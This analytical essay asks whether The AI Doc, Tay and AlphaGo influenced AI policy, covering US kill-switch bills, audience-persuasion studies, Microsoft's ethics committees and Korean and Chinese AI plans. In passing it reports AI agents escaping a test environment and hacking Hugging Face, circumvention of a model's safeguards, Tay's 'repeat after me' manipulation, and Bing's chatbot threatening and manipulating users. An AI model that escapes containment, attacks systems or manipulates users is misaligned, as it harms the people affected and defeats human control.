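In the documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, director Daniel Roher, who is about to become a father, asks researchers, critics and company heads what AI will do to his child's world. The film premiered at the Sundance Film Festival in January 2026, opened in American cinemas on 27 March, and reached Netflix on 15 September. The next day John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, asked the Senate to pass a bill requiring a "kill switch" in advanced AI models.

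Some people thought the timing was deliberate. On the conservative site RedState, Becker (2026), in *What Are the Odds?*, mentioned the release alongside the bill and called the film an "AI doomer doc" three years in the making. *Netflix's 'The AI Doc' sparks questions over its release timing* (2026), in The News International, quoted online complaints about "propaganda" and repeated talk of funding from large foundations without offering evidence for it.

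A standing agreement explains the film's Netflix release date of 15 September. Focus Features, the film's US distributor, belongs to Universal. According to *Sundance Documentary ‘The AI Doc’ Sets September Netflix Release* (Moore, 2026), Universal's films typically spend four months on its sister streaming service Peacock and then ten months on Netflix under this agreement. Four months before 15 September is mid-May, seven weeks after the film opened, which is an ordinary interval between cinemas and streaming. Netflix had announced the date in advance, and many other Universal films moved to Netflix in 2026 under the same contract.

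The bill could not have shaped the film either, and nobody could have planned the film around a Senate request in September 2026. The producer Daniel Kwan had been uneasy for years about technology competing with his work as a storyteller. According to Den of Geek's *The AI Doc Dreams of Making a Better Future*, his concern became urgent after he saw *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary about social media. Tristan Harris, a former Google employee who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a campaigning non-profit, also impressed him. In Focus Features' *The Human Beings Who Made The AI Doc a Reality*, Kwan recalled that talking to Harris and his co-founder Aza Raskin convinced him that companies were rushing to build AI without a plan. Another producer, Diane Becker, told Newsday that the film was out of date "literally the minute we started making it".

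The remaining possibility is that the film influenced the bill. The Express Tribune (2026), in *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, gives Kennedy's reasons for the bill, and a film is not among them. He argued that people must be able to shut down an AI system that becomes uncontrollable, and warned that models able to improve themselves might escape human control. He timed the bill around the congressional calendar. He told Everett and Gold (*Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026) that a broader AI bill would be impossible before the November elections and probably until the new Congress met. He thought a narrow bill that left the switch in companies' hands was the only thing he could get done.

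The proposal also came long before the film's release. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models, but the governor vetoed it. In July 2026, eight weeks before Kennedy's request, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. Their bill was stronger because it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies. A company that defied such an order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

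Lieu and Moran named two incidents they were responding to. Earlier that month, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In June, the Commerce Department had used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models after researchers found a way around the safeguards on one of them. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the bill addresses the problems behind both incidents. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* also presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face attack. Unlike the documentary, the attack was close to a focusing event in Birkland's sense.

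Kennedy's bill can't be credited to the film without ruling out everything else that happened that week. On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the industry had to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day, and Elon Musk added his support (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Senator Bernie Sanders, who had his own bill to ban superintelligence, was holding a briefing with AI researchers on the day of Kennedy's request. Senator Josh Hawley already had a bipartisan safety bill.

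The film may have influenced legislators more slowly, by changing the public mood over the spring and summer. But it took only about $1.3 million at the box office, which implies roughly 100,000 tickets, and few people can have watched it on Netflix between Tuesday's release and Wednesday's request. Lieu's office cited a poll in which 86 percent of voters favoured a guaranteed ability to shut models down, but the poll doesn't show whether the film contributed to that support. The film also had three release dates, at a festival, in cinemas and on Netflix, which made it more likely that one would fall near some step in Congress by chance. The evidence therefore shows that the film coincided with the bill, but not that it influenced it.

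Kennedy's request failed. He had asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a vote if no senator objects. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected that the requirement was so broad that it might cover search engines and the software doctors use to check prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI, but Kennedy rejected the idea, saying it would cause delay. Senator Mark Warner had just said of Congress, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," which is consistent with Kingdon's account.

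Campaigners planned around the film, although nobody seems to have coordinated it with the bill. In March the Center for Humane Technology told its followers that every new technology offers "a brief window to set the rules of the road", and that this was their window. Its companion post, *The AI Doc Opens Friday*, asked viewers to join a movement for humane AI. On the day of the Netflix release, the Center's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) called for public pressure to change "culture, law, and incentives" and asked people to host screenings, but did not mention Kennedy's bill. Harris and Raskin had helped to alarm the producer, then appeared in the film, and their organisation promoted it, so the film was partly a product of the campaign it then helped.

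The House bill's supporters relied more on the incidents. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, endorsed the bill and supplied the text for 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, which helps people call their representatives. The text cited the recent incidents and an open letter that more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed in July.

In October, Netflix released *AI Gone Wild*, a 27-minute reconstruction of the Hugging Face attack, less than three months after the breach. *New Instadoc Depicts AI Agents’ Unprecedented Hugging Face Cyberattack* (Pozirekides, 2026) describes the film as part of a series meant to come out while people are still talking about a story. If Congress passes a kill-switch law in the next year or two, someone will probably be able to point to the film as a precursor, although the House bill is nearly three months older than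 the film.

### Do such films inform people or spread hype?

Emily Bender, a computational linguist, gave Roher an interview for *The AI Doc*. Just after the film's premiere, Muldowney and Bender (2026) called it "a vehicle for hype of the doomer-booster variety" in *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*. They use "doomers" for people who expect AI to bring catastrophe and "boosters" for people who expect it to solve humanity's great problems. They think both groups exaggerate what the technology can do and so help to sell it.

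Muldowney and Bender complained that Roher talks first to the doomers and then to the boosters, and lets striking claims from both pass unchallenged, such as one speaker's claim that AI can uncover the patterns of the entire universe. In their account, the film treats the many different products sold as AI as one thing and mixes them with machines that don't exist. Roher presents a third round of conversations as a search for a middle way, but much of the footage comes from interviews he has already shown. He ends with the heads of the AI companies, on the premise that they hold the power. Muldowney and Bender took it as a bad sign that the companies' publicity teams reportedly liked the film.

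They preferred *Ghost in the Machine*, another documentary at the same festival, in which Valerie Veatch traces ideas behind AI back to eugenics and covers the industry's environmental damage and exploitative labour. Bender also appears in that film, so she isn't a neutral judge. But her comparison matters for institutions, because a film about machines escaping human control makes a kill switch look like the obvious remedy. A kill switch would do nothing for the workers who label training data, and viewers who have learned about AI only from Roher's film may not notice that gap.

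The film-makers instead described the film as a nonpartisan call to action, and the Center for Humane Technology argued that people can act only once they understand the situation. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), Harris compared AI development to an arms race and said that the race would change once everyone's fear of a shared disaster outweighed each competitor's fear of losing. If he is right, the campaign could work by frightening people. Roher said in the same programme that he was "really scared" himself.

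Events since January have weakened one part of the criticism. Muldowney and Bender treated loss of control largely as fantasy, and six months later OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked another company. The incident doesn't refute their complaints that Roher failed to check what he was told and neglected harms already under way. It also doesn't show that frightening an audience leads to better rules. Harris's argument depends on the fear reaching the people who run the companies and governments in the race. By September several company heads were already asking for a slowdown, but the Senate could not agree on a narrow bill.

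## Experiments and surveys on film audiences

Campaigners and their critics tend to assume that films about AI change what audiences think. If so, films could affect institutions through the national mood, which is part of Kingdon's politics stream. Researchers can test the assumption by randomly assigning people to watch a film or be reminded of one, and then comparing opinions. Random assignment matters because people who choose to watch a film about dangerous robots probably already differ from people who don't.

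### Reminding people of killer robots

Critics of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots said that its name frightened people with images from films. Carpenter tested this claim in a 2013 YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans. Half read a question about autonomous weapons in dry military language, and the other half read one about "lethal robots". A second question described the campaign either by its name or as an effort to ban "fully autonomous weapons". She reported on Duck of Minerva that the wording made almost no difference. Overall, 55 percent opposed the weapons and 53 percent supported the campaign for a ban, according to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*.

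Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young then ran a fuller experiment, *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), which they summarised for Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science-fiction films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half the sample answered these questions before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so the films were fresh in their minds, and the other half answered them afterwards. They also varied whether the survey called the weapons "killer robots".

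Neither the label nor the order of the questions had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. With about 500 people in each half and opinion fairly evenly divided, chance can produce a gap of up to about six percentage points. The result is evidence against a large effect on the general public, but the survey could have missed a small one.

People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons than everyone else, and the gap was wider when the film questions came first. The greater opposition among heavy viewers may have causes other than the films, since the researchers did not control who watched science fiction. The effect of question order is better evidence that films influence this group's answers, because the researchers randomized the order. But this effect appeared only among the most devoted viewers, a small part of the sample, which makes it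 less reliable than a result for the whole sample.

Young and Carpenter concluded that Americans dislike these weapons mainly because of the weapons themselves. When asked to explain their views in their own words, few respondents mentioned science fiction, and most gave philosophical, moral or tactical reasons. These answers are useful evidence but not decisive, since people can absorb an idea from a story and forget where they got it.

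The experiment also tested the effect of reminding people of the films, not the effect of the films themselves. By the time of the survey, most Americans had known about the Terminator for decades. If the films had made nearly everybody slightly more wary of armed robots, both halves of the sample would have shared that wariness, and comparing them would not have revealed it.

The public's opposition is also less firm than the 2013 figures suggest. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* (2026) notes that support in American experiments depends on the situation people read about. Many of those experiments used terrorist targets, which may have raised approval.

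### A whole film and a two-week follow-up

*Meaning Through Fiction*, by Appel and three colleagues, came closer to an ordinary cinema visit by showing each student one of two complete films. *Robot and Frank* is about an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia who befriends the robot that looks after him. The control film, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, is about journalists interviewing a man who says he has invented a time machine. The two films came out in the same summer, had similar lengths and ratings, and absorbed their audiences equally. After the researchers excluded people who missed the follow-up or already knew one of the films, 56 students remained, with an average age of 21.

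Students who saw *Robot and Frank* reported a clearer idea of what a care robot was than the control group did, scoring 1.00 point higher on a five-point scale straight after the film and 0.97 points higher about two weeks later. Earlier studies had also found that stories can have lasting effects. However, one of the statements the students rated was "I could name several chores in which service robots could support elderly people". The film shows a robot doing chores for an old man, so the measure partly tests whether students remembered the plot.

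The film did not make the students significantly more willing to use such a robot, or to let one care for their relatives. The difference was 0.16 points immediately and 0.12 points after two weeks. With so few students, the uncertainty is about half a point in either direction, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

Appel and colleagues emphasize an indirect effect. The film gave students a clearer idea of the robot, students with a clearer idea felt that it fitted their values better, and students who felt it fitted better were more willing to use one. Multiplying the strengths of these three links (1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79) gives an indirect effect of 0.30 points, which was statistically significant. But random assignment supports only the first link. The other two are correlations, and students who already liked robots might say both that the robot fitted their values and that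 they would use one, whatever they watched. The paper's closing claim that science fiction results in "greater acceptance" of a technology therefore goes further than the experiment supports.

The researchers suggested that a clearer idea of a robot might also put some people off, which would cancel out part of the indirect effect. They added that a film presenting technology as a product of human arrogance might have given more negative results. *Robot and Frank* is a gentle film, unlike most of those that people credit with influencing AI policy.

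### Dystopian fiction and political violence

Much larger effects appeared when researchers used frightening stories, although the stories were about governments, not machines. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments with 973 people. Some participants read an extract from *The Hunger Games*, in which a poor population rebels against a cruel regime, and watched nearly 18 minutes of scenes from the films. They then used a slider from 0 ("never justifiable") to 100 ("always justifiable") to rate various actions against a government that people see as unjust. A control group answered without reading or watching anything.

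Each experiment also had a third group. In the first, it read and watched *Divergent*, another story of rebellion in a future society. In the second, it watched violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* car-racing films, to check whether violence alone would change people's answers. In the third, it read and watched news about real protests in Thailand. These were the average answers on armed rebellion:

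| Participants | Control group | *The Hunger Games* | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 272 adults | 13 | 22 | 24 (*Divergent*) |
| 408 students at 28 colleges | 22 | 31 | No significant increase (*Fast and Furious*) |
| 293 students at one university | 24 | 29 | 23 (Thai news) |

Answers on violent protest followed a similar pattern, while support for civil disobedience did not change. Trust in politicians did not fall, although many people expect dark fiction to make audiences cynical. When Jones and Paris asked participants to guess the purpose of the study, only two guessed a hypothesis correctly, so participants were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

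In an essay that Critical Flame republished, the researchers described the first result as people being "8 percentage points more likely" to say that radical acts could be justifiable. The numbers are average positions on a slider, so the result does not mean that eight more people in every hundred came to approve of rebellion. Even after the films, the averages stayed well towards the "never" end.

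The third experiment is also weaker than the other two. The five-point difference between *The Hunger Games* and the control group on armed rebellion was not statistically significant, and *The Hunger Games* group differed most clearly from the group that had seen the Thai news. Jones and Paris used one-tailed tests, which detect a change only in the predicted direction and make significance easier to reach. Still, the first two experiments found increases of about nine points with quite different participants, which makes a fluke unlikely.

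The comparison with news is relevant to AI because film-makers and campaigners often say that a story will reach people whom reports have not moved. In this experiment, invented events changed opinions more than real ones did. But the news items had no hero and no ending, and American students may have cared less about Thailand. The experiment does not show which of these differences mattered. Participants also gave their answers in the same session, and the researchers acknowledged in Critical Flame that lessons from fiction may not last and that people may not act on them.

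### Surveys of science-fiction viewers

Surveys can cover many more people than experiments, but most only record what people watch and what they think. In March 2020, researchers at the University of Delaware surveyed 1,900 American adults online. UDaily's *Artificial intelligence* reports that 67 percent of frequent science-fiction viewers wanted more done to develop AI, compared with 55 percent of non-viewers. Paul Brewer, one of the researchers, found this fascinating because science-fiction films so often show AI as a threat.

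One explanation for the link between watching science fiction and favouring AI is that films make the technology exciting even when it goes wrong. But people who already like technology may choose to watch more science fiction. Something else, such as age or education, may also make people more likely both to watch these films and to favour AI. A survey that questions each person only once cannot show which explanation is right. Researchers can adjust for age and other characteristics they have measured, but not for those they haven't, such as a childhood interest in gadgets.

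In the same survey, 63 percent of people who used voice assistants such as Siri or Alexa supported developing AI, compared with 51 percent of non-users, also a 12-point gap. Using the assistants may have increased support, but people who distrust AI are also less likely to use them.

The Delaware result is compatible with Young and Carpenter's finding that heavy viewers were more opposed to autonomous weapons, although the two seem opposed. Somebody can want better medical AI and still object to machines that decide whom to kill. Together, the results suggest that asking whether science fiction makes people "for" or "against" AI is too crude.

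Interviews give a better idea of how people use what they have seen. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of them on science or technology courses: 30 in 2021–2022, before tools like ChatGPT spread, and 30 in 2024–2025, after they had. They asked the students to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI, however unlikely, and separately asked what they really expected.

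Many students immediately thought of *The Terminator* when they imagined the bad future, and about a third of the sample used a film as shorthand. One answered simply, "Like the Matrix!" Their good futures were vaguer, mentioning better healthcare or more security but few details. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction, so these images had spread well beyond its fans. The students thought milder versions of the problems in the films might be real, but they did not usually treat the films as predictions.

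A film can give people an example to cite without changing what they believe, which may explain why films come up so often in debates about AI even though experiments find little effect on public opinion. Vicsek and Pinter worry that people who can describe only bad futures in detail may find it harder to discuss what they would like governments and companies to build. Their interviews show that the students lacked detailed descriptions of good futures, but not that films were the reason.

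### Newer research on AI risk stories

At the end of 2024, Bode et al. observed in *Cross cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* that researchers knew relatively little about whether stories about AI influence different publics. Studies since then have mostly tested talks and written stories. According to Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, Tristan Harris told the Associated Press that he hoped *The AI Doc* would be "kind of like 'An Inconvenient Truth'" for AI. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on the film's audience.

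The largest reported shift came from a live event at Harvard in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity. The audience heard a talk and a two-sided conversation, and asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after. Their median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severely disempower humanity rose from 50 to 70 percent, and they became more confident in their estimates. The views of people who already knew the subject well changed less.

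*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* interprets these changes as people updating their beliefs. That may be right, but the study had no comparison group, and people who answer the same question before and after a persuasive talk may feel expected to change their answer. The audience was also unusual, because its members had chosen to spend an evening on the subject and the median member already thought catastrophe was as likely as not. A documentary's first viewers probably select themselves in a similar way, so a survey taken outside a cinema would have the same weakness.

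In *The As-If Machine* (2026), participants who worked with an AI to write personalised stories about distant policy risks felt the risks were closer than did people who read a plain description. The effect on attitudes was less consistent. The first of two studies found no clear effect, whether participants were initially favourable or unfavourable to AI. In the second, the stories shifted attitudes by 0.42 to 0.76 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), depending on the comparison and on participants' earlier views of AI. Unlike a cinema audience, the participants helped to write the stories.

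*Let's Get Reel* compared how an AI-generated video about foreign policy, a long text, a long text with pictures, and a short text affected people's policy preferences. The video changed preferences no more than the long text did, and all three long versions had more effect than the short one. An AI-generated clip in a survey is a poor substitute for a Hollywood film with popular actors, but the result suggests that some of film's apparent power comes from detail, which a good magazine article also has.

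### The public and the powerful viewer

None of these experiments can refute the story about Reagan and *WarGames*, because they measure averages over hundreds of people and the story is about one man who could put a question to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. If a film completely changed the mind of one person in a group of 500, the group's support for a policy would move by only 0.2 percentage points. A survey of that size would not detect the change, however much influence that person had over policy.

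There is some evidence that fiction influences people in government. Jones and Paris, writing on Good Authority, cite research by J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave, who found signs that Tom Clancy's military thrillers shaped key parts of foreign policymaking under Reagan and George H. W. Bush. Daniel and Musgrave call what people take from such stories "synthetic experiences".

A film that changed public opinion might still not change government policy. In Carpenter's 2013 survey, most American respondents already supported a campaign to ban autonomous weapons, but the United States later opposed negotiating a binding treaty.

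## Tay and AlphaGo: the institutions that followed March 2016

The evidence on whether Tay and AlphaGo influenced the institutions founded after March 2016 consists of dates, documents and the founders' stated reasons. Experiments can measure how a film affects an audience, but nobody can run such an experiment on a company's directors or a government's ministers.

AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, in a match held from 9 to 15 March. Eight days later Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that soon began posting racist abuse on Twitter. The AI institutions that followed were all founded in the months after both events, so we can't tell from the timing which event influenced them, if either did.

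| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind and agrees to set up an ethics board |
| 27 January 2016 | DeepMind announces that AlphaGo has beaten a professional player |
| 9–15 March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol by four games to one |
| 17 March 2016 | South Korea announces 1 trillion won for AI research |
| 23–25 March 2016 | Microsoft releases Tay, withdraws it and apologises |
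| 28 June 2016 | Microsoft's chief executive publishes principles for AI |
| 28 September 2016 | Five companies announce the Partnership on AI |
| 2016–2017 | Microsoft forms its Aether ethics committee |
| 20 July 2017 | China publishes a national AI plan |
| October 2017 | DeepMind opens an ethics research unit |
| 2019 | Microsoft forms its Office of Responsible AI |

### Tay's first day

Microsoft designed Tay to write like a good-natured young American woman and aimed it at people aged 18 to 24. Microsoft already had a chatbot in China, XiaoIce, with 40 million users, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* (2016). Tay was supposed to sound more natural as it learned from the people who talked to it. Users found that it would repeat offensive statements if they told it to "repeat after me". Tay was soon producing abuse of its own, and Microsoft took it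 offline after about 16 hours. Four years later, ITPro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* reported that it was still unclear whether Microsoft had built in the "repeat after me" function or Tay had learned it.

On 25 March Peter Lee, who ran Microsoft Research, apologised and wrote that his staff had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". He said Microsoft would bring Tay back only when it was confident that it could better anticipate malicious users. Five days later, staff accidentally put the bot back on Twitter during a test, and it began posting about drugs, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. They then withdrew it permanently.

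In his apology, Peter Lee treated Tay as a security failure that engineers could fix. He did not promise an ethics committee, a set of principles or any outside review.

### Did Tay lead to Microsoft's principles?

On 30 March, the day of Tay's accidental second release, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the company's developers' conference that AI should add to people's abilities, earn their trust and treat them with respect. He said Tay had not met this standard. Davenport (2019), in *What Does an AI Ethicist Do?*, dates Microsoft's interest in AI ethics from this speech. But chief executives usually spend more than a week preparing such speeches, so Tay may have given Nadella an example for points he already meant to make.

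In June, Nadella set out six principles for AI in the online magazine Slate. TechSmart (2016) quotes two of them, that AI must assist humanity and that it must be transparent. The others concerned human dignity, privacy, bias, and accountability, which would let people undo unintended harm. ITPro presents the essay as a response to Tay and says people now regard it as the origin of Microsoft's internal policies. But OnMSFT's *Satya Nadella* shows that he began the essay with "unsettling headlines about computers beating humans at games", including Go. When an interviewer asked him the next day whether AI would eliminate jobs, he replied that the real need was for guidelines for its creators, according to Huddleston and Murray (2016) in *CEO Daily*. He was therefore responding to worries about jobs and game-playing computers as well as any about chatbots.

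The best evidence for Tay's influence comes from Nadella. At the London launch of his book *Hit Refresh* in 2017, he said the episode had "really influenced our design principles" (Shepherd, *Tay scandal taught us to take accountability, says Microsoft CEO*). He then talked about foreseeing attacks and testing whether an AI system might get out of control.

Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft researcher, gives a different reason for the committee he co-founded, Aether ("AI and ethics in engineering and research"). In *Flourishing in the age of AI*, an episode of the podcast Pioneers of AI, he recalls telling Brad Smith, the company's top lawyer, in 2016 that they had to think about AI systems entering areas where only people had made decisions before. He does not mention Tay in the episode, nor does the committee's history in *Aether Committee*, on his website.

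Neither account gives the month of the 2016 conversation with Smith, so it may have come before Tay. The committee's founding date is also uncertain. Davenport and ITPro put it in 2017, while Horvitz and Microsoft's *Our approach to responsible AI* put it in 2016. Horvitz also calls 2017 the committee's first year, so he and Smith probably agreed on the committee in 2016 and it began work some months later.

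Both men had reasons to prefer their own version. Horvitz looks far-sighted if the committee grew out of his own concerns, and Nadella was promoting a book in which a leader learns from failure. But Horvitz had worried about the effects of AI long before Tay. As president of AI researchers' main professional association, he convened a panel on the subject in 2008–2009, and in 2014 he endowed a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford University.

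The committee's early work also fits his explanation better. In 2017 one of its working groups wrote criteria for "sensitive uses" of AI, which staff had to submit for special review before release. A use counted as sensitive if it could cause someone serious physical or psychological injury, affect their legal position or life opportunities, or restrict human rights. The criteria's examples include credit, housing, insurance, immigration status and criminal justice. Tay made no decisions about anybody, though a reviewer might have stopped it as a source of psychological injury or discrimination. Someone who set out to prevent another Tay would probably have started with chatbots and hostile users.

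Tay therefore probably hastened Microsoft's principles, especially the parts about testing and accountability. It may have made the company's leaders more willing to accept a committee, but it is hard to credit Tay with the idea. Similarly, the thalidomide disaster helped to pass a law whose main new rule addressed a complaint that predated it.

### From an advisory committee to company rules

Microsoft refined Nadella's list into six principles, which it published in *The Future Computed* (2018): fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency and accountability. Aether advised on how to apply them but could not make or enforce company policy, which became the job of the Office of Responsible AI. ITPro says the office was set up in 2018, while Horvitz says 2019, the year Natasha Crampton became its head.

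The office took over the sensitive-use reviews and, with Aether's experts, wrote the Responsible AI Standard, which turns the principles into requirements for product teams. In spring 2020, four years after Tay, most of the policies were still in a pilot phase, and Crampton expected them to cover the whole company in 2021. In June 2022, Microsoft published the second version of the Standard and announced that it would withdraw tools that purportedly read people's emotions from their faces.

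Microsoft gave up a product because of that decision, and there were others like it. Horvitz says that the reviewers considered hundreds of cases and sometimes stopped projects. According to his website, Microsoft also declined some customers' requests or put limits on them. These are real constraints, but nearly all the evidence for them comes from the people who ran the reviews. An outsider can't check which projects the reviewers let through, or how often managers ignored their advice.

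Microsoft's next famous chatbot put this arrangement under pressure. In February 2023 the company added a chatbot built on an OpenAI model to its Bing search engine. Within days the bot had threatened users and told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and he should leave his wife. Microsoft had withdrawn Tay within a day, but it kept Bing's chatbot running. It limited conversations to five exchanges, then began to relax the limit less than a week later.

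Microsoft later confirmed that this chatbot ran on GPT-4. According to Horvitz's website, Aether had organised a study of GPT-4 months before the model became generally available and had advised the product teams. The chatbot still misbehaved in public. Since Microsoft has not published the advice, outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers missed the problem, or flagged it and the product team released the chatbot anyway.

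In March 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had dismissed its entire ethics and society team during a round of 10,000 job cuts. The team, which helped designers apply Microsoft's AI principles, had about 30 members in 2020, but a reorganisation in October 2022 left only about seven. According to Platformer, a manager had told the team that Nadella and another executive were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly.

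The Office of Responsible AI and Aether both survived the cuts. According to Horvitz's website, the office runs the reviews and enforces the Standard, while Aether advises on new risks. Microsoft began publishing reports on this work in 2024, though it decides what they include. Both bodies have staff and internal authority, and they have outlasted public interest in Tay by years. But they have no legal force, so Microsoft could close them as it closed the ethics and society team.

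### AlphaGo against Lee Sedol

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. Go has far too many possible games for a computer to work through. AlphaGo used one neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples) to propose promising moves and another to estimate which side was winning. A search procedure combined their results to choose which move sequences to examine further. DeepMind trained the program on human games and then had it play against itself.

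DeepMind surprised researchers in January 2016 when it announced that AlphaGo had beaten a professional Go player. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called Go "the pinnacle of game AI research" in the World Economic Forum's *Man vs machine* (2016). The public paid much more attention in March, when AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in Seoul. Lee lost the first three games, won the fourth and lost the fifth.

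Like a product launch, the AlphaGo match was scheduled in advance and harmed nobody, so it was closer to one of Kingdon's symbols than to a focusing event in Birkland's sense.

### South Korea's trillion won

The South Korean government announced an AI research plan two days after the AlphaGo match ended. It would spend 1 trillion won (about $840 million) over five years, according to GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research*. Several companies were setting up a research centre near Seoul, and the government would pay for its core projects. President Park Geun-hye also announced a council to reorganise national research and development.

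Officials must have had at least parts of the plan ready, because two days is not long enough to design a five-year budget or persuade several companies to found a centre together. The government had been funding a question-answering system called Exobrain since 2013. Officials could still have chosen the date, the total and the presentation after the match.

People in South Korea at the time saw a change in priorities. In the South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal*, Park Dae-keun, an economist at Hanyang University, said that investing in AI had become "a popular government catchphrase" after the match, whereas officials had paid little attention to it before. Kim Yeoung-hwan, a professor of computing, told the newspaper in 2017 that little had really changed, but that government, business and the media had at least begun to see that AI mattered. Neither professor claimed to know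 how officials had drafted the plan, but their recollections and the timing make it likely that the match hastened it.

South Korea's 2016 plan was an investment programme, and the reports of it mention no ethical or safety rules. In March 2026 the government said it would invest 10 trillion won in AI that year through a state fund, according to the Associated Press of Pakistan's *S. Korea eyes 10 tln-won investment in AI sector via state fund*. That is fifty times the yearly average of the 2016 plan, although the fund invests in companies as well as research. By then ministers hardly needed AlphaGo to interest them in AI, and they wanted a Korean equivalent of Nvidia, the American chipmaker.

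### Was the match China's "Sputnik moment"?

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and the United States responded by sharply increasing its spending on science. Many writers say AlphaGo prompted a similar response in China. China's State Council, or cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017, sixteen months after the match in Seoul and two months after AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie.

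Much of the evidence that the Go defeats influenced the plan comes from one New York Times article, in which two unnamed professors who had advised the Chinese government said so. Others made the claim stronger as they repeated it. Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI* says the defeats "played a role" in China's ambitions. CNAS (2017), an article from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says they "galvanized" politicians. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's artificial intelligence strategy poses credible threat to US tech leadership* goes further still, describing the match as the moment when China learned that AI would decide future economic and military power and that China was behind.

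There is independent evidence that the match made an impression in China. Within weeks, Fortune (2016) reported that a Chinese team planned to challenge AlphaGo. According to Ding (2018) in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, military researchers held a workshop in April on what the match meant for command and decision-making. Ding also found that Chinese internet searches for "artificial intelligence" peaked that year just after the match. He called the match "a watershed moment" in the Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race* because it was broadcast all over the country.

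But Ding lists as a myth the idea that China's AI planning started with the July plan. A 2006 science plan had already set up large state "megaprojects" and called for more Chinese innovation. In 2015 the government added Made in China 2025, an industrial strategy, and Internet Plus, a programme to spread digital technology through the economy. A robotics plan came out in April 2016, too soon after the match for officials to have written it in response.

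In July 2016 the government named 15 new megaprojects, none of them for AI. It added a programme called Artificial Intelligence 2.0 only in February 2017. If the match had made officials reconsider their strategy immediately, as the two professors said, AI would probably have been on the original list. But the late addition suggests that AI rose in importance during the year after the match, which fits the Sputnik story.

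The addition also had an advocate in Pan Yunhe, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which had proposed Artificial Intelligence 2.0. He made the case for it in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016). By November 2017 he headed the 27-member committee that advised on the new national plan (CSET, *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*). Pan looks like a policy entrepreneur who had a proposal ready when the opportunity came. Wu, Lu and Zhu, who took part in various stages of the plan, date it "2015–2030" in *Towards a new generation of artificial intelligence in China* (2020). This may mean that work on it began before the match, though they could also have had an earlier programme in mind.

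The Ministry of Science and Technology had its own interest in the plan. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) describes a ministry that was losing influence and used AI to stay relevant. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* attributes the ministry's leading role to its experience with earlier AI programmes, which is a kinder explanation, though neither depends on Go.

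American policy was a rival influence on China's plan. The Obama administration published the first of three reports on AI in October 2016, and Chinese searches for the term jumped again. Some analysts noticed similarities between those reports and the Chinese plan. Chinese scholars whom Ding translated wrote that their country had followed the United States and Canada in issuing a national strategy. AlphaGo had not hurt Canada's national pride, so a government could evidently want an AI strategy in 2017 without that motive.

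In an article for the Asia Society, the investor Kai-Fu Lee pointed out how soon the plan followed Ke Jie's defeat. But the government had already made AI a megaproject three months before the defeat, so the defeat does not explain much. Meng (2023), in *This is China's Sputnik moment*, studied how people in China talk about AI and found that international investors and the state had come to use similar language. Investors who want money to flow into Chinese companies and officials who want larger budgets can both use a story about a national wake-up call.

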